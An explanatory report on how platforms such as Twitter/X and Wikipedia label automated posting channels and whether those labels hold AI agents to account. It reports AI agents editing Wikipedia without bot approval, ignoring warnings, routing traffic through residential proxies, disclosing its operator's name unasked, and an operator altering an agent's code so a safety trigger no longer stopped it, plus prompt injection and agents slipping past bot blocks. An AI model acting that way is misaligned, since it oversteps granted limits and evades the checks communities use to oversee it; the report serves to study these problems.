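# Interaction-channel provenance: how platforms label the way an action was taken, and whether the labels restrain AI agents

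## What channel labels record and how they are attached

Interaction-channel provenance is information about the route by which an action reached an online platform. A person can post a comment by typing it into a web page. A program can post the same comment through an interface meant for software, and an AI system can open the web page and type it in. Each of these routes is an interaction channel, and many platforms keep some record of which one an action took. A channel label is any such record, whether or not users can see it. Some platforms display the label, for instance as a "bot" tag next to an account name or a line under a post naming the app that sent it. Others keep it in logs that only their staff read.

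An agent is an AI system that takes actions on websites or services with little or no step-by-step human direction. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can be held responsible for it. The vendor, the company that supplies the underlying model, is often not the operator. Definitions of "agent" vary. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, counts any identified and authorised software that uses language models to interact with outside resources.

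A channel label records how an action reached the platform, not who wrote the text. If someone pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a comment box by hand, the text is AI-written but the channel is an ordinary browser. When a town council uses a scheduling app to send out notices its staff wrote, the channel is automated even though people wrote the text. Detectors of AI-written text and watermarks in generated images address authorship. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, reports that 3 of them support watermarks on the media they generate, and separately tallies how agents identify themselves to websites.

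A channel label covers only the last step of an action, from the agent to the platform. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls for a far broader record, with evidence of how much each developer, tool-maker and deployer contributed to a harm. It defines a party's contribution as the probability of the harm with that party's decisions minus its probability without them.

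### Four things a label might establish

A tag such as "bot" could concern four different facts: which software performed the action, which account the software used, which operator is responsible, and whether a human decided on this particular action. A label can establish one of these without establishing the others.

The most common mismatch is between the software that took an action and the operator who directed it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, describes a hypothetical network intrusion in which an agent identifies itself in the logs as a version of Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, probably did not order the intrusion. A user's mistake or malice is a more likely cause, but the logs have no record of who the user was.

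An account comes closer to identifying a responsible party, though people also steal, rent and share accounts. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls the task of linking an observed action to the operator behind it "agent attribution", and says it is difficult because the evidence is split. The affected platform has records of the accounts, the traffic and the harmful actions, while the vendor has session logs tied to a customer account, and neither can match its records to the other's on its own. The paper's example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in an evaluation it was running. No one connected the attack to OpenAI until the two investigations came together, and nothing in the traffic offered a standard way to do so. The paper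 proposes planting a distinctive string in content that the agent will read, then asking the vendor to search a narrow window of its logs for it. This works only for agents that call a vendor's hosted model.

Evidence that a human decided on an action is the rarest kind. Its best-developed form comes from payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's authorisation as signed "mandates" that are cryptographically bound to the contents of the transaction (*Provable Authority*, 2026). One mandate records the user's general instruction, and another records approval of a specific purchase. South notes that for pre-authorised tasks, the agent may generate the purchase mandate itself if the purchase meets the conditions of the original instruction. In that case the record shows that a person set the terms, but a person may never have looked at the purchase.

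### One comment by five routes

Suppose Ana, who has an account on a local news site, wants to post the comment "The Mill Road bridge reopens on Monday." In what follows, only the route the comment takes to the site changes.

If Ana types the comment into the page herself, her browser sends it to the site in a web request. The site can record her account, the time, her network address and technical details of the connection. It also receives a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the web client, typically by application, version and operating system (Mozilla, *User-Agent* reference page). A script on the page can also record clicks, scrolling and mouse movements. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) logged all of this on a test site in *Whose Agent Are You?*. Other readers see Ana's name and the comment.

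Now suppose Ana asks an agent to post the comment, and it does so in her own browser, where she is already logged in. The site receives the same account name, home network address and user-agent string, because the agent is using the same program on the same machine. Readers again see Ana's name and the comment. This overlap is common. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) point out in *FP-Agent* that many agents use browsers based on Chromium, the open-source project underneath Chrome, and so send a generic user-agent string, and that agents running locally often send their traffic from home networks.

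Behaviour on the page can still reveal the agent. Wang and his co-authors had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop, and reply in a forum on a purpose-built site. The agents' pointers jumped to each button with no movement in between. Several agents pasted or filled in whole texts at once, and those that typed did so much faster and more evenly than the students. A classifier trained on these behaviours scored 0.999 out of 1 on the F1 measure, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. One that used only the browser's technical characteristics scored 0.82. But the behavioural classifier's score fell as low as 0.63 on a kind of task absent from its training data, and the study covered only known agents.

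This kind of detection infers only what software is behind an unlabeled visit. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), a classifier that could answer only "human" or "bot" mistook 39.1% of agent sessions for human ones. Adding "agent" as a third answer removed the error on that benchmark, but the classifier recognized agents by a trace of browser automation, which doesn't show what the agent reasoned or what its user decided.

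The news site may also offer an API, an interface through which software reads from or writes to a platform. To use it in her own name, Ana creates an access token, a secret string that a program presents in place of her password. Any program that holds the token can post the comment, whether it is a ten-line script or an agent. The site can record that the comment came through the API and which token was used, but it cannot tell from the token what kind of program held it. Readers see only Ana's name unless the site marks API posts. According to South, services often log an agent's API call just as they would log the user's own action, so even the internal record may not distinguish the two.

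A registered app has an identity on the platform separate from any person's account. Its developer signs it up and receives an identifier, which the app presents when it connects. If the app posts the bridge notice as itself, readers see the app's name as author, perhaps with a bot tag. If it posts for Ana, they see her name, and the site can print the app's name beside it. Either way, the site can tie the comment to one piece of software and to whatever information it has about the developer, which is sometimes none. South criticises automatic registration schemes in which any client can obtain credentials with no link to a real developer or organisation, so that the platform accumulates identifiers it can't trace to anyone.

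Finally, Ana's agent might sign its requests. A digital signature is a value that software computes from a message using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a holder of the secret key produced the value and that the signed parts of the message have not changed since. The site can then record that Ana's comment came from a particular vendor's agent, with much stronger evidence than a user-agent string provides. It still identifies Ana only by her account. Readers see the same thing they saw when she typed the comment by hand, unless the site adds a visible label based on the signature.

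### Software acting in a person's name

The registered app posts for Ana through delegated access, which lets software act in a person's name with that person's permission. The usual mechanism is OAuth, an open standard. The app sends Ana to the platform's permission screen, where she logs in and approves a list of things the app may do. The platform then issues the app a token, which the app presents with every later request. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes the token as an expression of consent, scope and duration, which the user grants without sharing her password.

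Tokens differ in what they record about the software. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, a program A that acts for a person B receives B's rights within some limits and is "indistinguishable from B in that context". Under delegation, A keeps its own identity, and the token can name B as the subject and A as the actor. A platform can make a channel label from the token only under delegation. The standard lets the issuing server decide whether to produce a token with both names.

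OAuth suits agents poorly because it assumes that a person is present to consent and that one app connects directly to one service. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the relevant standards, argues that unmodified OAuth pushes agents into either replaying the user's own token or using broad, long-lived API keys, and that both destroy the accountability OAuth was supposed to provide. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that the user register the agent with her identity provider and issue it a separate token limited to certain tasks. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that platforms can't distinguish an agent that has valid user credentials but no identifying data from a malicious bot, so they can't honour the user's permission even if they want to. None of this applies to the agent in Ana's browser, which doesn't use the API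 and so never reaches the permission screen.

Even a well-made delegation token is weak evidence about any single comment. Ana approved the app once, perhaps months ago. The token shows that she allowed the app to post, but she may never have seen the sentence about the bridge.

### What a label rests on

Some labels are declared by the actor, and the standard example is the user-agent string. It has long been unreliable for innocent reasons. Chrome's string, for example, also contains the name Safari, and Mozilla's *Browser detection using the user agent* calls such strings "notoriously misleading". Users can also change the string, as Microsoft's *Navigator* documentation warns. An agent can present itself as a person's browser, and an unknown scraper can present itself as a well-known crawler. A site that blocks visitors by user-agent string therefore stops only those that identify themselves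 honestly, as http.dev's *user agent* reference page observes.

A platform-recorded label is based on what the platform observed, such as a post arriving through the API under a certain app's identifier, so the actor cannot simply write something else in the field. Readers can still infer too much from the label. "Posted from the web" is true of the comment that Ana's agent typed, but a reader who concludes that Ana typed it is wrong. Readers can also mistake a person's writing for a machine's if the person sends the post through a scheduling app and it gets an automation label. Stolen credentials are another weakness, because many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. If a thief posts with one, the platform logs the post under the victim's name and app.

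Signed labels depend on control of a secret key. A signature copied onto a different request is invalid if it covers the parts that differ, but anyone who steals or borrows the key can sign any request. Signed labels can also be misleading after prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in a web page redirect an agent from its user's task. The hijacked agent's requests still carry valid signatures, so the label correctly identifies the software even though neither the vendor nor the user wanted the action.

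### Four questions for comparing labels

Labels as different as a bot tag and a cryptographic signature can be compared by what they prove (the software, account or operator involved, or a human decision), how much automated activity carries them, how hard they are to forge or avoid, and what happens to those caught doing either.

A label's coverage is the share of automated actions that carry it. Coverage is hard to measure because nobody can confidently count the unlabelled actions, but counts of products give a rough substitute. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025, 7 published stable user-agent strings and network address ranges that a site could use to verify them, and 6 explicitly used Chrome-like strings and home or local addresses. Twenty-one had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent,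 signed its requests, though http.dev reports that Google has been testing signatures for one of its own agents. These counts don't measure traffic volume, and one popular agent may account for more traffic than a dozen obscure ones.

The difficulty of forging a label (carrying one that belongs to somebody else) should be estimated separately from the difficulty of avoiding one (leaving it off). A signature makes forgery hard but doesn't make avoidance any harder, because a site that accepts unsigned visitors treats a missing signature as normal. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they turned on the AI-blocking controls in the free service of Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. Six of their seven agents still completed every task. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which appears in its directory of verified bots, so the block probably worked because Manus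 had identified itself. Results like this give operators a reason to leave their agents unlabelled.

The consequences of being caught depend on what the label established. If a site knows only the account, it can suspend that account, but the operator can open another. If it knows the registered app, it can cut off the app's API access for every account that uses it. Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already reach the operator by combining platform records, infrastructure logs, financial trails and legal process. But they worry about throughput, because every incident needs its own investigation across several organisations, and agents can produce incidents faster than people can trace them.

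## Twitter's label naming the app behind each post

For long periods in the past, Twitter (now called X) showed the name of the program that had sent each post beside the date and time. It called this the source label. Posts from Twitter's own software were labelled "Twitter for iPhone", "Twitter for Android" or "Twitter Web App", and posts from other software carried that software's name. Twitter's help page *How to Tweet* advised readers who didn't recognise a source to learn more before deciding how much to trust the post.

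Developers chose a name when they registered an app with Twitter, and Twitter attached that name to every post sent with the app's credentials. Joe Dolson, who wrote a plugin that sends posts from WordPress sites to Twitter, explained this in *Twitter source label* to a user puzzled by the label on his posts. Dolson told him that the label is the name of the app the user created on Twitter's developer site. If that app's name didn't match the label, another program was sending the posts.

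Users of such tools couldn't opt out. Orias, in *Why do I see a source label on my tweets*, told customers of the posting tool Postcron that they couldn't remove the label. Twitter's own apps had labels too, so practically every post had a source label, whether a person or a bot had sent it. The sources varied, with Twitter's website accounting for only 22.6% of the posts in a 1% random sample from the early 2010s.

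According to 9to5Mac's *Twitter is bringing back its popular tweet client label on iOS* (2018), Twitter removed the label from its iPhone app and then from its website in 2012, to make posts look the same whichever program they came from, and restored it to the iPhone app in December 2018. In the years between, Twitter's API still supplied a source field for each post, so researchers could study labels that most readers never saw.

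### What the source field revealed

The field was useful for telling bots from people. Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues collected data on more than 500,000 accounts and sorted accounts into humans, bots and "cyborgs" in *Who is Tweeting on Twitter* and a longer version, *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts* (2012). A cyborg is a person assisted by a bot or a bot assisted by a person, such as an account that republishes a news feed automatically while its owner answers replies by hand. The three groups differed in when they posted, what they posted and their account properties.

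The researchers built a classifier on those differences. One component measured how regular an account's posting times were, since programs often post on a schedule and people rarely do. Another looked for spam in the text. A third examined account properties, including the mix of posting tools in the source field, and a final component combined the results to classify the account. Human accounts posted mainly by hand, through the website or a phone app. Bots relied far more on services that publish feeds automatically and on programs connected to the API, and cyborgs used both kinds of tool. The source field was good evidence of automation, but the researchers combined it with other evidence because a tool's name doesn't show how someone used it.

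The best-known use of the label concerned Donald Trump's account during the 2016 presidential campaign. Todd Vaziri, a visual effects artist, suggested that Trump wrote the most inflammatory posts himself on a Samsung Android phone, while staff wrote the milder ones on iPhones. The data scientist David Robinson tested this by separating the account's Android and iPhone posts and comparing their words. He found that words expressing negative feelings such as anger or fear were roughly 40–80% more common in the Android posts, as quoted in Boing Boing's *Trump only writes the angry tweets* (2016). The two groups did not differ significantly in positive emotions.

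Scientific American's *Only Some of @realDonaldTrump's Tweets Are Actually Donald Trump* reported that the analysis had proved Vaziri correct, which goes a little beyond what the label could establish. Robinson showed that posts from two apps on one account differed systematically in tone, which makes two or more authors very likely. The label could not show who was holding the Android phone, so attributing its posts to Trump depended on outside knowledge of which phone he used. A pattern across many posts also can't establish who wrote any particular one.

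Other disclosures were merely embarrassing. iMore's *Twitter will stop outing Android makers who tweet from an iPhone* reports that the actress Gal Gadot promoted her new Huawei phone in a post sent from an iPhone, and that the account for Google's Pixel phones used an iPhone to write to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. The label was informative in these cases because the senders, who would not have volunteered the information, had no say in it.

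### Where the label misled

Twitter determined which registered app had sent a post, but the developer chose the app's name and, as Dolson pointed out, could edit it. The label therefore combined a platform record with a name the developer declared. A developer could give a spam program a bland or reassuring name. Even honest names could hide which software had sent a post. Each WordPress site owner who used Dolson's plugin registered a separate app, so the same plugin appeared under as many names as it had users.

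The larger weakness was that posts made by software operating Twitter's own website or phone app got the official label, just as the comment that Ana's agent typed into her browser looked like one she had typed herself. When Chu and colleagues did their work, bots had less reason to use the website or app because the API was cheap and easy to use. For an AI agent that can operate a browser, the website is about as convenient as the API, so the difference they observed between the tools used by people and by bots would probably be a weaker clue now.

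### The removal of the label

Musk announced the end of the label on 14 November 2022, within weeks of buying Twitter. He called it a "waste of screen space & compute" and wrote that no one knew why Twitter had it. Android Central's *Elon Musk teases the end of 'Twitter for iPhone' labels on tweets* pointed out that Twitter's help pages explained why. Chris Messina, a product designer quoted by iMore, remembered a different purpose. The label gave credit and visibility to outside developers, including the makers of Tweetie, which Twitter later bought and turned into its own iPhone app. It also showed whether someone was posting from a phone or a desktop. Neither explanation describes the label as a defence against bots, which may be part of why nobody at the company defended it on those grounds.

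On 20 December 2022 the company also removed the source field from the data available through its API, according to X's *Changelog*, which gives no reason. A data field takes up no screen space, so only the computing part of Musk's explanation could apply to it. This removal damaged outside scrutiny more than the first, because researchers could no longer rely on the field as they had between 2012 and 2018, when Twitter's own apps hid the label. X must still know which app sends a post through its API, since it bills, limits and suspends developers app by app.

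### A label that operators switch on

By then Twitter had another label, specifically for bots. It began testing the label in September 2021 with 10 developers it already had a relationship with, who volunteered to label 532 accounts. About 500 of those accounts belonged to one person, the artist and software engineer Andrei Taraschuk, according to Twitter's *The secret world of good bots*. The trial could show little beyond whether cooperative developers found the label workable. In February 2022 Twitter made the label available to everyone who ran a bot, as Telangana Today's *Twitter rolls out labels to identify bot accounts* (2022) reported.

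To switch the label on, the operator connects the bot to an account that a person runs. The word "automated" then appears with the linked account under the bot's name and handle on its profile, and the word may also appear on its posts. X's *About automated account labels* says that an account with this label is not run by a human. Unlike the source line, which identified the software, the automated label identifies an operator, or at least another account that claims to be one. X's description of the process doesn't mention any check on who controls the linked account.

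X's developer guidelines require operators of all automated accounts that use its API to enable the label, state in the profile that the account is a bot and who operates it, and link it to a human-managed account. The guidelines also prohibit bots from impersonating humans or hiding that they are bots. X's help page attributes the labeling requirement to the company's automation rules, but the April 2026 version of X's *Automation rules* contains no such requirement. Although the label is mandatory for API bots, in practice it appears only if the operator turns it on.

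### X's rules on automated posting in late 2026

The automation rules are mostly about conduct. Bots may post weather reports, news feeds and similar material, but they may not like posts, send unsolicited bulk messages, or reply to strangers because their posts contain a keyword. A bot that uses AI to write replies needs X's written approval in advance. Before an app takes automated actions in a user's name, its developer must describe the actions to the user and get express consent to them. The user's one-time approval of the app through OAuth is not enough. The developer must also stop the actions when the user asks.

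X requires all automation to go through its official API and may permanently suspend accounts for scripting the website. In principle, this stops bots from getting the official label by scripting the site, as they used to. In February 2026, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, stated the policy more broadly, warning that if no human was tapping on the screen, X would probably suspend the account and all associated accounts, even if the user was only experimenting, Social Media Today reported. He said X meant to support legitimate agents eventually, and advised people to wait before connecting them or, if they couldn't wait, to use the API.

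The API has become more restrictive. Since 23 February 2026, a program can use it to reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned the replying account or quoted one of its posts. According to Cubbins (2026), the limit applies to the free, pay-per-use and ordinary subscription plans, but not to enterprise customers or "public utility" apps. In April, X removed automated likes, follows and quote posts from all self-service plans and raised its charges to $0.015 for a post and $0.20 for a post with a link, according to *変更履歴*, the Japanese edition of its changelog. These measures limit what a bot can do through the API, whether or not it is labelled. They also give a dishonest operator more reason to use the website, where posting is free and X has to detect the automation before it can act.

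In July 2026 Bier announced that X had found and removed 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to automate replies. Most of them posted about artificial intelligence to build an audience and attract paid promotions. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (2026) collected his posts, including one about a spammer who had changed methods 40 times in six months as X blocked each one. By then X was taking 12 to 18 hours to respond. At least one user complained of a wrongful spam notice, and X reinstated the account about 12 hours after the user requested a review. Bier did not say which channels the 42,000 accounts had used, so the figure can't show how well the February limit worked. But the removal came five months after that limit, when some people evidently still found it worthwhile to post replies by chatbot.

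X has since added tests that do not depend on the channel. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether a human runs a suspect account. In November, X also showed advertisers examples of new labels for AI-generated posts, which concern authorship rather than the channel. An automated system would apply them with an explanation, so that creators could dispute mistakes (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). Under terms in force since 9 October 2026, users who hand their accounts to an agent are responsible for features that act autonomously on their behalf (X, 2026, *Updates to our Terms of Service*).

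### A label on every post and a label on request

The source line appeared on nearly every post, but readers had to interpret it. If they saw an unfamiliar app name, they had to work out whether it belonged to a bot, a scheduling tool or an unusual phone app. The automated label identifies an account as automated and names the account responsible for it, but only if the operator chooses to use the label. An unlabelled account on X may belong to a person, a developer who has never read the guidelines, or a spammer, and readers can't tell which from the missing label. Operators who wanted to hide automation under the old system had to send posts through Twitter's own software, whereas now they only have to leave a setting alone.

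The source line also applied to a single post, whereas the automated label applies to the whole account. The source line could change from one post to the next, which suited the cyborgs that Chu and colleagues found. If a shopkeeper scheduled the morning's offers through an app and answered customers from a phone, the source lines would distinguish the offers from the answers. With the automated label on, readers will think a machine wrote the answers, and with it off, the scheduled offers will look as if they were posted by hand.

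A duty to label is also hard to enforce, because X first has to find the unlabelled bot some other way, and by then it can suspend the bot. But X could label bots that use the API without the operator's cooperation. It knows which app is posting and could show the app's name, as Twitter did for years, and Reddit has a comparable label for apps.

X applies a label itself in one case. In August 2026 it opened an API for businesses to build chatbot accounts, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*. Every bot built with it belongs to a developer's project and carries the words "Automated by" followed by the handle of the account that owns the app. The bot has no password or login, so it can be operated only with its access token, which the developer can revoke at once. But the permissions that X lists for these tokens cover only reading posts and reading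 and sending direct messages, not writing public posts, and a developer can narrow the list but not extend it.

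## Wikipedia's bot flag

On the English-language Wikipedia, a "bot flag" on an account shows that a committee of volunteers has approved the software running it. An operator on X, by contrast, can label a bot by changing a setting. Volunteers write Wikipedia's articles and make and enforce most of its rules, which differ between language editions.

The May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy defines a bot as a program that, once its operator has launched it, can make changes without a person deciding on each one. The policy gives three reasons for holding bots to strict standards: they can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny than a person's, and a faulty or misused bot can cause severe disruption.

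### How a bot gets the flag

The operator first creates a separate account for the bot. The account's name should show that it is automated, usually by ending in "Bot", and its user page (the public profile page) must prominently identify the operator's own account. The operator is responsible for everything the bot does and must repair any damage it causes.

Next, the operator files a public request with the Bot Approvals Group, technically experienced editors whom the community has approved for the job. The request describes exactly what the bot will do, whether a person will supervise it, and how often and how fast it will run. The operator has to show that the task is harmless and useful and that other editors want it done. Newcomers are at a disadvantage because, under the policy, operators should be editors in good standing with experience of the kind of work the bot will do.

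A member of the group then usually authorises a short trial. The bot makes a limited number of real edits while the operator checks them and fixes mistakes, and anyone may comment on the results. The group sometimes skips the trial for simple, uncontroversial tasks, especially if it trusts the operator. If the group approves the task, a bureaucrat (a volunteer who can assign user rights) adds the bot's account to the "bot" user group.

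Approval covers only the task in the request, and a completely new task usually needs separate approval. The policy quotes an editor named Headbomb, who compares approval to a driving licence. People who drive without a licence can get into trouble however well they drive, and people with a licence still may not run others over.

The flag mainly affects the recent changes page, a running list of edits across the site that volunteers watch for vandalism and mistakes. The software hides flagged edits from this list by default, because a bot repairing thousands of links would otherwise bury everyone else's edits. The flag also relaxes some of the technical limits on an account. Unlike X's "automated" label, it therefore gives operators something valuable for disclosing their bots. But fewer people see the bot's edits as they happen, so Wikipedia relies heavily on the approval process to catch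 problems beforehand. The edits remain in each article's public history.

According to Wikipedia's glossary of bot terms, "bot flag" can mean either membership in the bot user group or a mark on an individual edit. Only the mark hides the edit. Members of the group may mark their edits, but some bot edits are unmarked, so a reader who filters recent changes for unmarked edits can still see edits by an approved bot.

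In March 2025, Wikipedia listed 292 accounts with the bot flag, more than 400 former bots, and 2,742 approved tasks, some of which involve no editing. These figures measure the size of the approval system but not how much bot activity carries the flag.

The bot flag establishes more than most labels do. It shows which account the software uses and which editor is responsible for it, and the public request shows what that editor promised the software would do. The flag doesn't establish the operator's legal name, which Wikipedia doesn't ask for. It is hard to forge because only a bureaucrat can assign it, so an impostor would have to take over an approved account. However, an operator can easily avoid the flag by running the software from an ordinary account.

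### Tags and semi-automated editing

Wikipedia also tags individual edits. The tags appear beside an edit in change lists and page histories and describe how the editor made it, for example on a phone or with a particular tool. Ahamed, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of Wikipedia's special tags and their implications*, examined all 301 tags that existed on 9 May 2025. They queried public copies of Wikipedia's databases to find each tag's first use and count its edits, then checked some of the results by hand.

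Wikipedia's own software adds some tags, such as "mobile edit", so these are platform-recorded labels. A table in *Decoding Wikipedia's Metadata*, by Wang, Ahamed and colleagues, lists "mobile edit" on about 70 million changes. According to the same table, users and bots apply the tag for AutoWikiBrowser, a program for making repetitive edits quickly. That tag is therefore closer to a self-declared label, and an edit without it may still have come from AutoWikiBrowser.

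Most of the tools that have their own tags are semi-automated, meaning the software prepares an edit and a person decides whether to make it. Twinkle, which volunteers use to undo vandalism and send warnings with a few clicks, is among the most popular. Ahamed and colleagues found its tag on 9,788,150 edits. They attributed 7,173,736 of these to human editors and 12 to official bots, and could not classify the rest.

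Under the bot policy, a semi-automated tool needs neither a separate account nor the flag if a person makes the actual decision. But people can click "approve" without looking, so the policy allows editors to treat very fast semi-automated editing as bot editing. In unclear cases, the Bot Approvals Group decides which rules apply.

The policy also covers bots that make edits at other users' request. It recommends that such a bot use OAuth, the delegated-access standard described earlier, to edit from the requesting user's account. A bot that edits from its own account must verify the requester's identity by a method that is hard to fake and publicly name them, normally in the edit summary. This is one of the few labelling rules that connect a particular automated action to the person who requested it.

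An old edit without a tag may have been made with Twinkle or AutoWikiBrowser, because both tools were in use years before their tags appeared. Twinkle's developer was using it in February 2007, but its tag first appears in September 2020. For AutoWikiBrowser, the gap is more than 11 years.

The tags are also a poor guide to AI use. Wang, Ahamed and Matthews (2026), in *Exploring the Spectrum between Human Editing and Bot Editing with Wikipedia Metadata*, conclude that the tags capture many degrees of automation between a hand-typed edit and a bot's, but that editing with generative AI remains largely untracked. Ahamed and colleagues propose new tags, including "llm-generated" for text written by a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Wikipedia's software could add this tag automatically only if it could recognise such text. Otherwise the editor or the tool would have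 to add it, which since March 2026 would usually mean disclosing a breach of the rules.

### Research on bots without the flag

The flag can miss bots, so researchers cannot rely on it alone to separate bots from people. In *Bot detection in Wikidata using behavioral and other informal cues* (2018), Hall, Terveen and Halfaker looked for unflagged bots on Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister project, where people and bots edit a shared database of facts. They used a classifier they had trained to recognise bots by their editing behaviour and other informal signs.

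The classifier's ROC-AUC of 0.985 means that, given one random bot and one random human, it will rate the bot as more bot-like 98.5% of the time. Its PR-AUC of 0.845 summarises what share of the contributors it picks out are bots as it is adjusted to catch more of them. The PR-AUC is more informative when bots are rare. For example, if 10 of 1,000 contributors are bots, a classifier that catches 9 of them and wrongly picks out 5% of the people will pick out about 50 people along with the 9 bots. Neither score is an error rate for a classifier in use, which depends on the threshold for counting a contributor as a bot.

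The researchers also examined editing sessions by "anonymous" contributors, who edit without logging in. Bots commonly appear among them because the software loses its login and keeps editing. Wikipedia's bot policy addresses this by allowing bots to edit only while logged in and requiring new ones to use a check that stops them when they aren't. Carelessness therefore probably explains some unflagged bots, and a rule like this can reduce their number without anyone having to catch them.

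Hall and his co-authors found that unflagged bots can also distort research by making human behaviour look significantly different from what it is. This matters for Ahamed and colleagues' counts. They first looked for bots by searching for account names containing "bot", but of the first five such accounts to have used Twinkle, only one was a registered bot. The others included RobotGoggles and NinjaRobotPirate. Although this 80% error rate rests on just five names, it led them to switch to Wikipedia's own list of more than 2,000 current and former bots. Using the list avoids mistaking people with "bot" in their names for bots, but it means counting every unregistered bot as a person.

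The 2018 classifier is of limited help with AI agents. It was trained on bots of its time, many of which did repetitive work on structured data. An agent that writes one article, pauses, and then answers a question on a discussion page has a very different edit history.

### TomWikiAssist

AI agents, including OpenAI's, reached Wikimedia sites in 2026. The best-documented case on the English Wikipedia is an account named TomWikiAssist. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* dates the account's first edits to the first week of March, but the agent later wrote on its blog that it had been editing for weeks, which would put the start in February. It worked on topics related to AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several articles. It named three of them, "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight", in a post quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia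 Articles*.

Volunteer patrollers review every new article, and on 6 March they flagged the account because its prose read like AI output, not because of a channel label. The Wikipedian considered the "Long Bets" article a competent summary that could have passed a casual review. The agent would have avoided the check on new articles if it had only made small changes to existing ones.

According to ForkLog, an editor called SecretSpectre was the first to notice the account and contacted it, and the agent immediately replied that it was an AI. It was built on Anthropic's model Claude and ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on its own. The agent then added a notice to its user page stating that an AI agent operated the account and that "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing" of its content. This self-declared label appeared only after the articles had been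 published and an editor had contacted the account. It also wrongly assigned responsibility to the agent. The bot policy requires the user page to identify the human operator's account so that editors can hold a person responsible.

One editor posted a string of characters meant to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped responding. Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, then blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. Blocked accounts can normally still write on their own talk page, which is the account's discussion page. Less than a week later, Lebleu asked there what the agent had been for, in case it was still active. The agent answered at length the next day and, without being asked, gave the full name of its supposed operator.

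An editor tried the string again, but it did not work. The editor checked the history of the agent's code on GitHub, a software hosting site, and found that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that the string did not work, which is true only of the second attempt. The agent posted a complaint accusing the editor of incivility and harassment, and asked uninvolved editors to pursue the complaint because the block prevented the agent from filing one formally. It then lost access to the talk page as well.

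Accounts of the agent's pace conflict. The Wikipedian describes it as matching a human editor's speed and volume. In its blog post of 12 March, the agent wrote, "I hadn't filed for approval, I was editing at scale, I got blocked. Fair." Neither source gives an edit count. The blog is weaker evidence because a language model is describing its own conduct and leaves out the complaint. In any case, the agent attracted attention because of its writing, not its pace.

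404 Media identified the operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial company Covexent. According to Gizmodo, Jacobs said that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. He called the ban an overreaction and objected to the string and to the editors' efforts to identify him. According to the agent's blog, Jacobs told it to edit Wikipedia, but it chose the articles and published its changes without his approval. If that is accurate, the account was a bot under the policy's definition. Jacobs also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, so the blog is poor evidence that the agent was acting independently.

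Editors did get a name, but they could not easily use it. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing an editor's real identity without consent, and an agent can invent a name as easily as disclose one. The approval process avoids both problems by asking for the operator's Wikipedia account. The operator files the request publicly from that account, which has an editing history and a reputation to lose.

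### HermeneuticMind

On 19 March editors reported the next suspected agent, an account named HermeneuticMind, to the Administrators' Noticeboard, where volunteers bring problems that need an administrator. They said it was making AI-written edits to a range of articles. It ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections so that it appears to come from ordinary households. The account then went quiet, and an administrator blocked it. The Wikipedian's report doesn't name an operator or a model.

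Both accounts were blocked, but the editors learned much more from the first. They found out which model and software TomWikiAssist used, and could eventually compare the agent's version of events with its operator's. They had only the edits to go on for HermeneuticMind. If its operator came back under another name, the account and network address would probably not reveal the connection. Operators who follow such cases may also notice that TomWikiAssist was blocked despite its disclosure and that its operator was named in the press.

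Two cases are too few to show how common either kind of agent is. Editors discovered both by recognising the writing, so the cases provide no evidence about agents whose writing did not stand out.

### The March 2026 rule on AI-written text

On 20 March 2026, a day after the HermeneuticMind report, English Wikipedia adopted a stricter guideline on AI-written text. It prohibits using large language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and adopt some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to help translate articles from other language editions, if they know the source language well enough to check the result.

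The previous, narrower guideline, as quoted by Willison (2025), prohibited only the use of models to create new articles "from scratch". TomWikiAssist's articles had broken that rule too, and the bot also lacked approval.

Lebleu proposed the new version with help from WikiProject AI Cleanup, volunteers who find and remove AI-written material. In *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026) report Lebleu's explanation that the community had been too divided for earlier proposals, but that "holdouts of cautious optimism" were now "turning to genuine worry". Maiberg reports in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* that the result was 40 to 2. This is consistent with Adair (2026), who writes in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors took part.

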